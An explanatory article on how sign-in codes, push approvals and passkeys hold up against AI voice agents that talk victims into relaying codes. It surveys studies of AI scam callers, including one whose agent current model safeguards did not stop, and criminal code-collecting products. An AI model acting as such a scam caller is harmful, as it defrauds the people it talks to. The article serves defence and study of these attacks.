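# Which authentication schemes hold up against AI agents that talk to their victims

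## How sign-in codes work and why a relayed code is accepted

Authentication is an online service's check that a person controls the means of signing in to an account before it lets them in. For a long time the only check was a password. Banks, employers and shops have since added a second check, most often a one-time password (OTP), or one-time code, which is a short number that the user receives or generates, types in, and can use once. Anyone who persuades the owner to reveal that number can use it in the owner's place. Criminals have done this by telephone for years, and AI agents can now hold the conversation by voice or chat without a human caller. The three kinds of defence are cryptographic keys that work only at the genuine web address, signatures computed over the details of each transaction, and software that scores how and where a person is acting. How well each one resists a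 persuasive caller depends on what the caller asks for.

### Factors, relying parties and session tokens

Security engineers sort evidence of identity into three factors: something the person knows (a password), something the person has (a phone, a hardware token) and something the person is (a fingerprint). Two-factor authentication requires two different factors. The service that checks the evidence is the relying party. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the rules that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes for government services, distinguishes the "verifier" that checks the evidence from the relying party that acts on the result, but for most consumer accounts one company does both.

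When the check succeeds, the relying party issues a session token, a long random string that the browser stores, usually in a cookie, and sends with every later request. The relying party then checks only this token until the user logs out or the session expires. An attacker therefore needs a valid code only long enough to exchange it for a session.

NIST's guidelines class a code-generating app as something the person has, because only the device holding the right secret can produce the code. KrebsOnSecurity (2021), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs, argued instead that a password and a code typed into the same browser are two things the user knows. The second description is more useful for defence against a caller, because a victim can read out a six-digit code during a call but can't hand over the phone.

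### How a code is made

The codes in authenticator apps come from two published standards, one built on the other. *HOTP* (M'Raihi, Bellare and colleagues, 2005) sets out the core method. The app and the relying party agree on a secret key when the user sets up the app. To make a code, the app feeds the key and a counter into a keyed hash, a function that scrambles its inputs into 20 bytes that nobody without the key can predict. Because 20 bytes are too many to type, the app reads the lower half of the last byte as a position, takes the four bytes that start there, and keeps the last six digits of the number they form.

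In the standard's worked example, the last byte is 5a in hexadecimal. Its second digit, a, is ten, so the app takes the four bytes starting at position ten, 50 ef 7f 19. In decimal that is 1,357,872,921, and the code is the last six digits, 872921.

M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues (2011), in *TOTP*, replaced the counter with the clock. The app counts the seconds since the start of 1970, divides by 30 and drops the remainder:

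T = floor(seconds since 1 January 1970 / 30)

code = last six digits of Truncate(HMAC(K, T))

K is the shared secret, HMAC is the keyed hash, and Truncate is the step that picks out four bytes. The relying party has the same secret and roughly the same time, so it does the same calculation and compares the result with the submitted code. Because a code may arrive late, the 2011 standard lets the relying party also accept the code from one earlier time step.

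The design is strong against guessing. The chance of a correct guess is about the number of codes the server would accept at once, times the number of tries, divided by a million. With two acceptable codes and ten tries before a lockout, that is one in 50,000. Seeing old codes does not help an attacker predict the next one. The 2005 analysis concluded that an attacker can do no better than brute force, and that still holds within its assumptions. But it did not cover an attacker who asks the user for the current code.

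Text-message codes look the same to the user, but the relying party generates them instead of the phone. It draws a random number, stores it, sends it over the phone network and waits for it to come back through the browser. NIST requires the code to have at least six digits, work only once and expire within ten minutes, and it requires a limit on failed attempts. The phone network adds a weakness because a criminal who persuades the mobile operator to redirect the victim's number receives the messages directly. Delivery by text or voice call is the only method that Temoshok and colleagues classify as "restricted". A service that uses it has to warn its users, offer them an alternative and plan for when NIST no longer allows it.

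### A relayed code, second by second

A relay, also known as an adversary-in-the-middle attack, passes what the victim supplies to the real service while it is still valid. The test values in the 2011 standard can illustrate such an attack. For a sample secret, the code, cut to six digits, is 081804 for the half-minute starting at 01:58:00 UTC on 18 March 2005 and 050471 for the next half-minute. Suppose a caller who already has the victim's password poses as the victim's bank.

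| Time | On the call | At the real bank's server |
|---|---|---|
| 01:57:50 | The caller enters the stolen password on the bank's site | The password is right; the site asks for a code |
| 01:58:04 | The victim opens the app and sees 081804 | |
| 01:58:12 | The victim reads the code out | |
| 01:58:20 | The caller types it in | The server computes 081804 for the current half-minute, finds a match, and sends a session token to the caller's browser |

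If the caller had taken until 01:58:45 to enter the code, the sign-in would still have worked. The server would have computed 050471, found that it didn't match, and then checked the code for the previous 30 seconds, 081804, which matched. The server would have rejected the code from 01:59:00.

Accepting each code only once does not stop the caller, who uses it first. If the victim typed the same code into the bank's site at 01:58:25, the server would reject it. NIST's guidelines allow a service to warn the user when a used code is submitted again. That warning is sensible, but a victim who has read the code to a caller has no reason to enter it anywhere else.

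Shortening the time a code stays valid does little to stop a relay. An honest user needs enough time to read the code, type it and send it over a slow connection, and relaying it adds only a few seconds, or less than one if software does it. M'Raihi and colleagues chose 30 seconds as a balance between security and convenience, and acknowledged that a third party who obtains an unused code can use it while it is still valid.

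A time-based code is computed only from a secret and the time. It doesn't depend on the web address the user is looking at, the browser that will submit it, or the sign-in attempt it is meant to complete. The server can therefore verify that the right device produced 081804 within the last minute, but not whom the code was meant for. A text-message code is generated for one particular sign-in attempt, but in a relay the attacker started that attempt. The real service texts the code to the real customer, who passes it to the attacker, and the attacker enters it in the session it was issued for.

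People who understand relay attacks still fall for them. In March 2025 one fooled Troy Hunt, who runs the breach-notification site Have I Been Pwned and had spent part of the previous day discussing phishing-resistant sign-in with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. *A Sneaky Phish Just Grabbed my Mailchimp Mailing List* recounts how Hunt, jet-lagged, entered a password and an app code on a fake page, saw the page hang, and realised the mistake moments later. Hunt changed the password at once, but the attackers had already exported a mailing list of about 16,000 records. The export took under two minutes, according to SC Media. The attack used only an email and an automated page, and nobody spoke to Hunt. Hunt called the code "completely useless" against an automated relay but still advises people to turn codes on, which is fair, since a code does stop a thief who has only the password.

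### What NIST means by phishing-resistant

NIST's July 2025 guidelines define "phishing-resistant" sign-in as a protocol's ability to keep secrets and valid outputs from reaching an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", the person signing in. It doesn't matter how the person reached the impostor. A method fails the test if it is safe only when users check the address bar or hang up on strangers.

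Temoshok and colleagues then exclude every method in which the user types the output by hand. Manual entry does not tie the output to the session in progress, so an impostor can relay it. The rule applies however the number was made, so it covers text-message codes, app codes and the numbers on a dedicated hardware token, even one that requires a fingerprint before it shows anything. The methods that qualify use cryptographic authentication, in which the device's answer depends on the connection or on the verified address of the site.

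One-time codes do resist replay, which is easy to confuse with resisting relay. If an eavesdropper records a code and sends it again after the real sign-in, the server rejects it because it has already accepted that code once. NIST lists one-time codes as replay-resistant for that reason. In a relay, the attacker's sign-in is the first use of the code, so the server accepts it.

NIST has not banned codes. A service at the middle of its three assurance levels must offer a phishing-resistant option, but only the top level requires everyone to use one. Many accounts will keep accepting codes for some time, although the trend is away from them. Okta's *Why basic MFA isn't enough to defeat modern phishing* (2026) reports that adoption of phishing-resistant methods has risen 63% since 2024, while the use of text messages has declined. Okta sells such methods, and the figure describes its own business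 customers, so it is a poor guide to what banks offer the public.

### Push approval and number matching

Push approval replaces the typed code with a notification. After the user enters a password, the relying party sends the notification to an app on the user's registered phone, and the user taps to approve. In the simplest form, the user chooses yes or no, and an attacker who has the password can trigger repeated prompts until the user taps yes to make them stop. NIST calls this authentication fatigue.

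An earlier remedy was to show the same number on the sign-in page and in the app, and ask the user to approve if the two matched. The 2025 guidelines no longer accept this because, according to Temoshok and colleagues, people approve without comparing. Offering a short list of numbers to pick from is no better, since a user can guess. The user must now transfer the secret from one device to the other by typing or scanning it, which at least shows that somebody is taking part in the sign-in.

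Number matching meets that requirement. The sign-in page shows a number, and the user has to enter it in the app. Microsoft has turned it on for all push notifications in its Authenticator app, and users can't opt out. Plain yes-or-no prompts remain on unpatched Windows servers, in some remote-access set-ups, and when someone signs in to a Microsoft mobile app on the same phone that runs Authenticator. Microsoft argues that the risk is no greater in this last case because the prompt appears only on the device that began the sign-in.

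Number matching works well against an attacker who sends prompts blindly, because a user who is irritated into responding still has no number to enter. However, an attacker who starts the sign-in sees the number, so a caller can get past this defence by telling the user what to enter, as Okta's *Phishing kits adapt to the script of callers* (2026) points out. Okta's researchers examined phishing kits that let the caller change the page in the victim's browser to match the conversation, so that a prompt the victim never asked for seems to belong there. Unlike an app code, the number identifies one session, but the user cannot see that it is the wrong one.

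### The code-collecting bots

Criminals automated requests for sign-in codes well before software could hold a conversation. OTP.Agency, a British subscription service, placed recorded calls to people whose passwords its customers already had. The recording warned of unauthorised activity and asked for the code, which then appeared on the customer's screen. According to figures from Britain's National Crime Agency in Computer Weekly's *Three sentenced over OTP.Agency MFA fraud service*, the service targeted perhaps more than 12,500 people in over 65,000 calls between September 2019 and March 2021. The basic plan cost £30 a week.

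Others took its place after it closed. KrebsOnSecurity described several in September 2021, citing the security firm Intel 471. Users of one claimed that it worked about 80% of the time, but that figure deserves little weight because it comes from satisfied customers of a criminal service and counts only calls that the victim answered and for which the caller had correct personal data. A later operation called Estate tried to trick nearly 100,000 people in about a year from mid-2023, according to TechCrunch reporting cited in KnowBe4's *Scam Service Attempts to Bypass Multi-factor Authentication*.

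All of these services depended on fixed, recorded scripts, so unlike an AI caller, they could not answer a customer's unexpected questions.

### Four things a caller can ask for

A code is one of four things a caller can ask for, and a defence that stops one may do nothing about another.

The victim reads out or types a sign-in code, and the attacker uses it to start a session in the victim's account. This works for any code a person can see, whatever produced it.

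With an **approval**, the victim taps yes or enters a number that the caller supplies. The attacker again gets a session, this time without the victim telling the caller a secret.

The caller gets the victim, or an employee at the help desk, to change the account by adding a new way of signing in or resetting an old one. NIST's guidelines treat changing the registered phone number as adding a new authenticator, and they describe replacing lost authenticators as the weak point of many systems. The attacker's access can outlast the session. In Hunt's case, the intruders had also created an API key, a credential that programs use, which Hunt had to delete separately after changing the password.

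In a payment scam, the victim signs in on their own device, using whatever method the bank provides, and sends the money as the caller directs. The attacker never needs to sign in. NIST's list of threats to authenticators does not include this, and its definition of phishing resistance does not cover it, because the victim has not given an impostor a secret or a valid authenticator output. The bank has correctly identified its customer, so to stop the payment it would need evidence about the transaction itself, such as a code computed over the amount and the payee, or some sign that the customer is acting on another person's instructions.

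## What AI callers have been shown to do

To relay a code by telephone, a thief must keep the victim talking while operating the real site before the code expires. A conversational attacker is an AI agent that does both with no human on the call. Researchers have mostly tested these two tasks separately, and none of the experiments below measured how often people give an AI caller a live code for their own account. Any estimate of that rate has to rely on related results and on what security companies have seen criminals use.

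### Operating the site during the call

Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, tested whether an AI agent could carry out the technical steps of a scam. They connected GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had recently gained real-time speech, to tools for operating a web browser and directed it to attempt five scams from a list by the Texas attorney general. The researchers played credulous victims themselves. They ran each scam five times against real services and counted a run as a success only if the login worked or the money or gift card was transferred.

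| Scam | Successes in 5 runs | Browser actions | Seconds | Cost of a successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a Gmail login | 3 | 5 | 112 | $0.28 |
| Stealing an Instagram login | 2 | 4 | 77 | $0.19 |
| Cryptocurrency transfer | 2 | 16 | 122 | $0.12 |
| Bank transfer (Bank of America) | 1 | 26 | 183 | $2.51 |
| Gift card, posing as the tax office | 1 | 13 | 86 | $0.17 |

Nine of the 25 runs (36%) succeeded. Only the bank transfer involved a code. The agent obtained the username and password, entered them in six browser actions, and found that the bank required a second factor. It asked the victim for the code the bank had sent, then took 20 more actions to submit the code, choose a recipient, fill in the amount and date, and send the money. Several of these actions failed at first, and the agent repeated them until they worked. Even with the retries, the whole call lasted about three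 minutes, well within the ten that NIST allows for a texted code.

The bank transfer succeeded only once, so its time and cost come from a single call. The $2.51 doesn't include the four failed attempts. If each of those cost as much, the one completed transfer cost about $12.50, which is still very little compared with what a bank account may hold. Most of the expense came from feeding the bank's long web pages into the model.

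In many of the scams, the agent failed mainly because it misheard a username or password. Voice agents have improved since then but are still unreliable. In *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test on simulated phone tasks, eleven agents completed an average of 63.1% of all calls and 52.2% of the complex ones. These were ordinary tasks, not scams, so the results can't be used to measure progress from 36%. Agents still seem to go wrong in about half of long calls, but this matters less to a criminal than to a company because the criminal can dial the next number.

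Fang and colleagues deliberately left out persuasion by using a victim who believed everything. *ScamAgents* (Badhe, 2025) went further, with an agent that plans a scam over a whole conversation and turns its lines into lifelike speech. The safeguards built into current models did not prevent it. This is evidence of what the software can produce, but measuring how often people go along with it requires human participants.

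### What people say they would do

*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study with human participants. It reports a survey experiment with 4,100 US adults and follow-up interviews with twelve people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of 37 conditions. Each participant heard one recording or read one transcript, rated the caller on five-point scales, and indicated whether they would do what the caller asked. The recordings used voices from six AI systems, with human voices for comparison. The five scam stories were a problem with a MasterCard account, a problem with a Gmail account, a request for a donation, a police call about a grandmother, and a sister in distress.

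Overall, 16.5% answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked whether they would have complied. The rate was highest, at 36.1%, for the distressed sister, whose voice the researchers had cloned with ElevenLabs software.

Callers who want a sign-in code usually claim there is a problem with an account, and that approach worked much less well than the sister call. Heiding and colleagues report the difference as odds, the number of people who comply divided by the number who don't. The sister call's 36.1% rate corresponds to odds of 0.361 / 0.639, or about 0.57. That is 5.33 times the odds for the MasterCard call, which were about 0.11, or roughly one person in ten. The Gmail call did not differ significantly from the MasterCard call. One in ten is therefore a better starting point for code theft than the headline 36%, and it still includes people who were unsure.

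In all of these results, people with nothing at stake said what they would be willing to do, and it is hard to tell which way that biases the result. The true rate could be higher, because someone filling in a survey has time to think and a recording can't respond to doubts as a live caller can. It could also be lower, because answering "unsure" on a form is much easier than reading a code to a stranger, and many people would never have picked up the phone.

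A clone of a familiar voice might work better than the cloned sister's 36.1% suggests, because the researchers made the recordings in advance and participants did not hear their own sisters. But the sister call also had a more alarming story than the account calls, so the survey can't separate the effect of the voice from the effect of the story. A human voice asking for a donation reached 32.6%, which suggests that the story accounted for much of the effect.

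### What people do on a live call

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) came closer to a real attack in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*. They built ViKing, a system that transcribes what the person says, passes the text to a language model and reads the reply aloud over an ordinary phone line. ViKing called 240 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants.

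Stealing from the participants would have been unethical, so the researchers had each one play a secretary at a fictitious company. Each participant received a sheet of company information, some of it sensitive, and took three calls. Two callers had harmless business, and the other tried to obtain the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's username and password, or the secretary's social security number. The participants did not know beforehand that the callers were software or that one of them was dishonest.

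ViKing extracted the information from 124 of the 240 participants (52%). The researchers gave participants one of four levels of warning, with 60 people at each level. Among those told only to behave professionally, 46 (77%) disclosed the information, compared with 20 (33%) of those told that the company had suffered phone scams and that employees were responsible for protecting its information. Education, age, gender and profession made no statistically significant difference.

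In 48 of the 116 failed attempts, the participant neither refused nor complied but put the caller off, for example by offering to pass the request to a colleague or asking for an email. Figueiredo and colleagues also found that longer calls succeeded less often. Both findings support using procedures that slow a caller down.

Unlike the recorded-message bots, ViKing could answer questions, but this didn't always help. When one participant asked whether the caller knew the chief executive's name, the bot invented one, and the participant hung up.

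The 52% should not be applied to bank customers, and Figueiredo and colleagues warn against extrapolating. The participants were giving away fictitious data belonging to a fictitious company, in a role whose purpose was to help callers. That differs from giving away one's own banking code, especially as many banks print a warning beside it. The drop from 77% to 33% is more informative than either number alone, because role-play inflated both.

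### Whether people can tell that the caller is a machine

Public advice on AI scams often tells people to listen for an artificial voice. The experiments give little support for this.

In the survey by Heiding and colleagues, participants correctly identified AI voices 70.3% of the time but human recordings only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time. They took most of the human voices for AI as well because they had become suspicious of callers in general. Those who used AI often were no better at telling the voices apart than those who had never used it.

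Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, ran a smaller test with scam openings of ten to fifteen seconds. They wrote four scripts, about bank fraud, tax fraud, a lottery and a prize, and had AI voices and American men each deliver them both calmly and urgently, for 16 clips in total. The 22 participants were right 37.5% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI.

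Participants explained their choices by pauses, filler words, rhythm and emotion, often with some confidence. But the researchers had written the same "ums" and hesitations into both versions of each script, so those cues could not have helped anyone tell the human and synthetic voices apart. The study used only two synthetic voices and two human readers, so one stilted reader could account for much of the below-chance score, and the result doesn't show that people are reliably wrong. There is better evidence that they are unreliable. Bhatti and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 56 studies that reached that conclusion about faked media generally, and *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024) reports the same for cloned voices.

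The ViKing trial seems to show the opposite, since 82% of participants said they had recognised the AI at once or after a few exchanges. They were asked after the researchers had told them the callers were software, so hindsight probably raised the figure. The technology was also easier to recognise in 2024, when participants complained of lags, interruptions and an oddly measured way of speaking.

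If the 82% is accurate, though, 43 people failed to recognise the AI early on, while 124 disclosed the information. Even if all 43 disclosed it, the other 81 gave sensitive information to a caller they had already taken for a machine. This fits the survey, where a caller's persuasiveness was the best predictor of compliance, whether or not the listener thought the caller was human. Real companies also use automated callers, so a synthetic voice doesn't prove fraud. Even if people could be taught to recognise one, it would not help them much.

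### What a call costs and what it earns

Figueiredo and colleagues put the cost of one ViKing scam call at about $0.39, for an average of 109 seconds. Nearly three quarters of that paid for the synthetic voice. Dividing by the success rate gives the cost of a successful attack:

no warning: $0.385 / 0.77 = $0.50

strongest warning: $0.385 / 0.33 = $1.16

If one call in ten succeeded, as the survey suggests for account stories, each success would cost about $3.85. At one in a hundred, it would cost $38.50. These figures cover the phone line and the models, but not phone numbers, stolen passwords, or the work of turning a hijacked account into money.

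Heiding and colleagues also estimated profit. A human caller at US wages would lose $27 an hour. Three of the six AI voices, those from Llama, OpenAI and Play.AI, would also lose money. The other three, from Gemini, Sesame and ElevenLabs, would earn between $1 and $3 an hour. The researchers put the cost of building the system at $16,120, based on 260 hours of an engineer's time at $62 an hour. Working around the clock, an ElevenLabs caller would take 226 days to recover that cost, a Gemini caller 282 days and a Sesame caller 655 days. These times imply hourly profits of $2.97, $2.38 and $1.03 respectively.

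The estimate of seven months of continuous calling assumes a single phone line, but software can make many calls at once. A hundred lines each earning $2.97 an hour would recover the $16,120 in a little over two days. Whether they would earn that much depends on having enough good targets and enough ways to move the money, both of which are harder to scale up than phone calls.

The estimate is also fragile because a margin of one to three dollars would vanish if slightly fewer people complied in real life than on the form. The comparison with human callers depends even more on its assumptions, because criminals seldom pay US wages. In an online comment, Heiding, the survey's lead author, wrote that a worker in the Philippines on about $2 an hour would still be more profitable than the AI voices, though he expected that to change in the coming years. Some scam labour is even cheaper. For *Love,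 Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from online romance scams in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors whom criminal syndicates had forced to write to victims. AI would save such an operation little on labour, although software doesn't need a guarded compound that police can raid.

### What criminals are using

Telephone attacks were already growing with human callers. Tech.co's *Voice-Based Phishing Sees a "Significant Surge"* quotes a report in which voice phishing was the second most common way into organisations in the intrusions that investigators examined in 2025. It accounted for 11%, behind software exploits at 32% and ahead of email phishing at 6%. The figure doesn't separate human callers from AI ones. Doing so requires looking at individual operations, and those that security companies have described in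 detail vary considerably in how much they automate.

The most automated system is ATHR, a product that Abnormal AI's *AI Meets Voice Phishing* described in April 2026. Criminals can buy it for $4,000 plus a tenth of their profits. It sends emails that contain a phone number and no link, so the victim makes the call. ATHR passes the call to either a human operator or an AI agent. The agent follows a fixed script that ends with a request for a six-digit verification code, while fake sign-in pages for eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and Coinbase, collect passwords.

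Abnormal AI says the agent can handle the entire conversation, so one person can run campaigns against several brands at once without hiring callers. Its evidence is the platform's own screens. One showed 243 interactions and 12 active sessions, but there is no count of how many went to the AI agent, ended with a code, or involved real victims. Abnormal AI also sells the kind of email filtering that it recommends as a defense against ATHR. The report is good evidence that criminals can buy an AI agent built to ask for codes, but weak evidence of how well it works. The price is about a quarter of what Heiding and colleagues estimated it would cost to build such a system from scratch.

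Okta's *Behind the scenes of a vishing operation* (July 2026) uses material from a confidential source to describe Work Panel, a different kind of product. A hired human does the talking, using separate phone software because Work Panel can't place calls. A manager uses the panel to watch the victim's browser and send it from one fake page to the next to match the conversation. The panel also automates tasks such as setting up a fake sign-in site with the target company's branding, which takes minutes.

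The design prevents callers from seeing the passwords and codes they help to capture, so they have nothing to steal. Operators recruit callers through public underground channels, pay them for each success and replace them easily. Okta describes the caller as "increasingly treated as interchangeable labor". Because callers follow a script, operators could presumably replace them with software without changing much else, although Okta does not report that anyone using Work Panel has done so. Operators also have less financial reason to switch, because an unsuccessful human caller costs them almost nothing.

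Okta thinks Work Panel's author probably built it with substantial help from AI coding tools, based on the look of the interface. This is only a guess, though a reasonable one.

The third case is a group that Okta calls O-UNC-053 and has tracked since March 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Okta Links ShinyHunters-Associated Vishing Group to New INCEPTION Data Leak Site* (2026), its stolen data used to appear on the site of the extortion group ShinyHunters, and since mid-November has appeared on a new site called INCEPTION. Okta's researchers describe operators who talk employees into sharing one-time codes and approving push notifications over the phone, while a phishing kit captures what the employees type. The group then copies company data and threatens to publish it. It has targeted technology, healthcare, finance, retail and several other industries. Here too, the reported automation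 is in the kit, not the calls. The kit is not built to defeat passkeys, which are sign-in keys that a device will use only at the genuine site's address.

Other operators have used similar kits. Okta's *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* (2026) covers one group that used passkey set-up as its pretext. Criminals have also begun to use AI agents for work that involves no conversation. Okta's *Agentic attack tools accelerate reconnaissance of identity flows* (2026) describes a campaign of probing, fake registrations and attempted intrusions across hundreds of Okta customers' sign-in systems. The campaign grew sharply in October and early November.

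AI callers that ask for a code exist as products, but the intrusions that security companies have documented best relied on human callers. Part of the reason may be that investigators learn about the calls from victims, and the listening tests show that people are poor judges of whether a voice is human. AI calls may therefore be more common than the reports suggest.

### Cheaper calls or more persuasive ones

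Heiding and colleagues conclude from their survey that the main risk today comes from the economics of automation, not from "superhuman" persuasion, though they don't rule that out for future systems. If they are right, AI callers do what human scammers have always done, but to more people and for less money. JPMorganChase's *AI is making social engineering easier than ever* (2026) goes further, claiming that AI makes these attacks both more persuasive and easier to scale. The bank sees many fraud attempts, but its article doesn't demonstrate this claim.

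An email experiment supports the first view. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, sent 101 people one of four kinds of message and counted how many clicked the link. The click rate was 12% for ordinary phishing messages, 54% for messages by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI messages, and 56% for AI messages with some human involvement. The sample is too small to show that the AI and the experts were equally effective. If the groups were about equal in size, each had about 25 people, and the experiment could have missed a real difference of 20 points in either direction. KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* reports a Brigham Young University study in which people fell for AI-written scams more often than for human-written ones.

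The best evidence that AI persuades better than people do comes from the romance-scam research by Gressel and colleagues. In a week-long experiment, 22 participants exchanged text messages with two partners they believed were people, though one was a language model. At the end, each partner made a request. *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that the request was to install an app. The model got 46% to comply, compared with 18% for the human operators. Participants also reported significantly more trust in the model.

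This striking result deserves to be taken seriously because the participants really did act, and they compared the two partners without knowing what they were. But in a group of 22, the difference is roughly ten people against four. It also depends on a week of friendly conversation. A model is always available, doesn't tire and can recall earlier conversations, which helps in a relationship that develops over days. A caller who wants a sign-in code has two or three minutes with a frightened stranger. Patience may not help much there, and in the ViKing trial longer calls did worse.

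For code theft, the economic reading is the better supported of the two, though AI did not make mass calling possible, since OTP.Agency had already done it with recordings. A human who can answer a customer's questions has to be paid or coerced, while an AI agent can answer them, though not always well, for closer to the price of a recording. To be useful to a thief, the agent only has to be persuasive enough to get past the customer's first objection.

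Voice cloning is the most likely exception, since no human caller can sound like a particular person's sister. It matters most when people comply because of who is calling, such as a relative asking for money or a manager giving an instruction. Few people know the voice of anyone at their bank, so a clone adds little to a call about a suspicious login.

Warnings also protect people less when calls are cheap. In the ViKing trial, the strongest warning cut the disclosure rate from 77% to 33%, but an attacker can make up for that by calling 2.3 times as many people, which adds 66 cents to the cost of each success.

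## The case for origin-bound keys

Warnings alone do not stop AI callers that cost little to run, so supporters of origin-bound keys want to eliminate one-time codes. An origin-bound key is a private key that signs only for the web address the browser is really visiting. A passkey is an origin-bound key made under the FIDO2 and WebAuthn standards. The customer approves a sign-in with a fingerprint or PIN, so there is no code for a caller to talk them into reading out.

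### Who makes the case

NIST built this idea into its definition of phishing resistance, which does not rely on the user's vigilance. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body that develops the passkey standards, objected while NIST was revising its guidelines that the agency gave codes and push prompts the same standing as cryptographic keys. It argued that this misled companies into thinking the methods were equally strong. The 2025 guidelines only partly addressed that objection. Liu (2025), in *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025*, advises Okta's customers to require phishing-resistant methods for all sensitive access and to drop text messages from their sign-in policies.

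Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took longer to recommend passkeys. Whitehouse, David C and James L (2025), writing for the centre, called passkeys the future of authentication but saw "significant bumps in the road". By April 2026 the centre had decided to recommend them wherever a service supports them. NCSC's *Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in* (2026) classes every traditional second factor as "inherently phishable", including app codes and push approvals. The centre considers large-scale attacks on correctly implemented passkeys unlikely because criminals can no longer relay a credential easily.

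That last argument applies directly to AI callers, whose main advantage is low cost. Cheap calls can be profitable even when few succeed, but if none can succeed, making more calls only increases the attacker's costs.

Okta sells sign-in software, and the FIDO Alliance represents companies that make passkey products. NIST and the NCSC, which have nothing to sell, reached much the same view.

### Creating a passkey

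W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the standard usually called WebAuthn, sets out the rules. W3C, the World Wide Web Consortium, publishes the common standards for browsers and websites. WebAuthn involves the relying party's server, the browser, and an authenticator, the hardware or software that holds the keys. The authenticator may be part of a phone or laptop, or a separate USB security key.

Registration happens once for each key. The server sends the browser a random value, the account name and the domain the key will belong to, which the standard calls the relying party ID. The browser checks that this domain matches the site it is visiting and passes the request to the authenticator. The authenticator asks the user for a fingerprint, face or PIN, then generates a new key pair for that domain alone. It keeps the private key and returns the public key, which the server stores with the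 account.

Anyone who copies the server's database gets only public keys, which can check signatures but can't make them. With an authenticator app, the server and the phone must both store the secret that generates the codes, so a server break-in can expose it.

The standard lets someone register a passkey while signed in with just a password. A new key is therefore only as trustworthy as the session that created it, and enrolment needs its own defences.

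### Signing in

At each later sign-in, the three components do the following:

1. The server sends a challenge, a fresh random value that is 32 bytes long in the standard's examples, and names the domain whose key it wants, such as bank.example.
2. The browser compares that domain with the address it is visiting. The address must be the same domain or lie beneath it, so a page at login.bank.example may ask for a bank.example key. If they don't match, the browser stops.
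3. The browser writes a short record called the client data. It contains the type of operation, the challenge and the origin, which is the site's address in a form such as https://login.bank.example. The browser sends a hash of this record to the authenticator, along with the relying party ID.
4. The authenticator finds the key it made for that domain and asks the user to approve. If it asks for a PIN or fingerprint, it checks the answer itself. Yubico's *WebAuthn Developer Guide*, from a maker of security keys, explains that this information never travels over the network.
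5. The authenticator signs, and the browser returns the signature and the signed data to the server.
6. The server checks them and issues a session token.

The signature covers two pieces of data joined end to end:

authenticator data = SHA-256(relying party ID) || flags || counter

signature = Sign(private key, authenticator data || SHA-256(client data))

The symbol || means "followed by", and SHA-256 is a hash function that turns any input into 32 bytes. The flags take one byte, in which one bit records whether somebody touched the device and another whether the device checked a PIN, face or fingerprint. The counter takes four bytes and can help reveal a copied key, though many passkeys leave it at zero. In an ordinary sign-in the authenticator therefore signs 32 + 1 + 4 + 32 = 69 bytes.

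The browser fills in the origin, and the web page can't change it. The user doesn't supply it either, so what a caller has told them about the site makes no difference.

The server has to confirm each part of what comes back:

| What the server checks | What it must find | What can go wrong if it doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Type | A sign-in, not a registration | It may accept data made for another purpose |
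| Challenge | The value it issued for this attempt | An attacker can replay an old signature |
| Origin | One of its own addresses | A relay can succeed if the browser's check fails |
| Hash of the relying party ID | The hash of its own domain | It may accept a response meant for another domain |
| User-present flag | Set | Software may sign with nobody at the device |
| User-verified flag | Set, if the service counts the PIN or fingerprint as a factor | Possession of the device is enough |
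| Signature | Valid under the stored public key | Anyone can sign in |

### Where a relay fails

Suppose a caller persuades a customer of bank.example to open a page at bamk.example, which the caller controls. The caller's software connects to the real bank, starts signing in as the customer and receives a challenge. To continue, it needs the customer's key to sign that challenge, whereas a bank that used codes would require only six digits from the customer. The software therefore forwards the bank's request to the fake page.

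| | Genuine sign-in | Relay through the lookalike |
|---|---|---|
| Address the browser is visiting | bank.example | bamk.example |
| Domain in the request | bank.example | bank.example |
| Browser's check | Match; the request goes to the authenticator | No match; the browser stops |
| Origin in the client data, if the browser went on regardless | https://bank.example | https://bamk.example |
| Server's check | Match; the customer is signed in | No match; the server rejects the attempt |

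The relay fails in the browser, before the customer sees a prompt. The caller's software could change the request to ask for a bamk.example key. The browser would allow this, but the customer's authenticator has no such key. If the customer had earlier created one on the fake page, the bank would reject its signature because it would have no matching public key.

If a browser fault let the original request through, the authenticator would sign with the genuine bank key, but the client data would still contain https://bamk.example. The bank's server would check that address and reject the sign-in. If the relay software rewrote the address as https://bank.example, the hash of the client data would change and the signature would no longer verify. The software can't make a new signature without the private key.

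Browsers let any page under bank.example request a sign-in with the bank's keys, including a page on a forgotten subdomain that criminals have taken over. The server can reject such a sign-in by accepting only the exact addresses where it runs its sign-in page.

The newest edition of the standard relaxes the matching rule for companies with several domains. According to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* (2026), browsers supported this before W3C finished the text in August. The company publishes a list of its related addresses on the domain the key belongs to, and the browser checks that list. A lookalike site can't add itself because the list is on the real site.

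A caller who skips the fake page has little to ask for over the phone. The customer may know a PIN, but it only unlocks the key on the customer's own device. The signature never appears on the screen, so the customer can't read it out. The caller's remaining options are to make the service accept a weaker method (a downgrade) or to steal the session token after a genuine sign-in.

### Binding to a name and binding to a connection

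WebAuthn signatures depend on the site's name, a method NIST calls verifier name binding. NIST also recognises channel binding, in which the signature covers an identifier for the encrypted connection. The US government's identity cards work this way, signing messages that are unique to the connection between the user's computer and the server.

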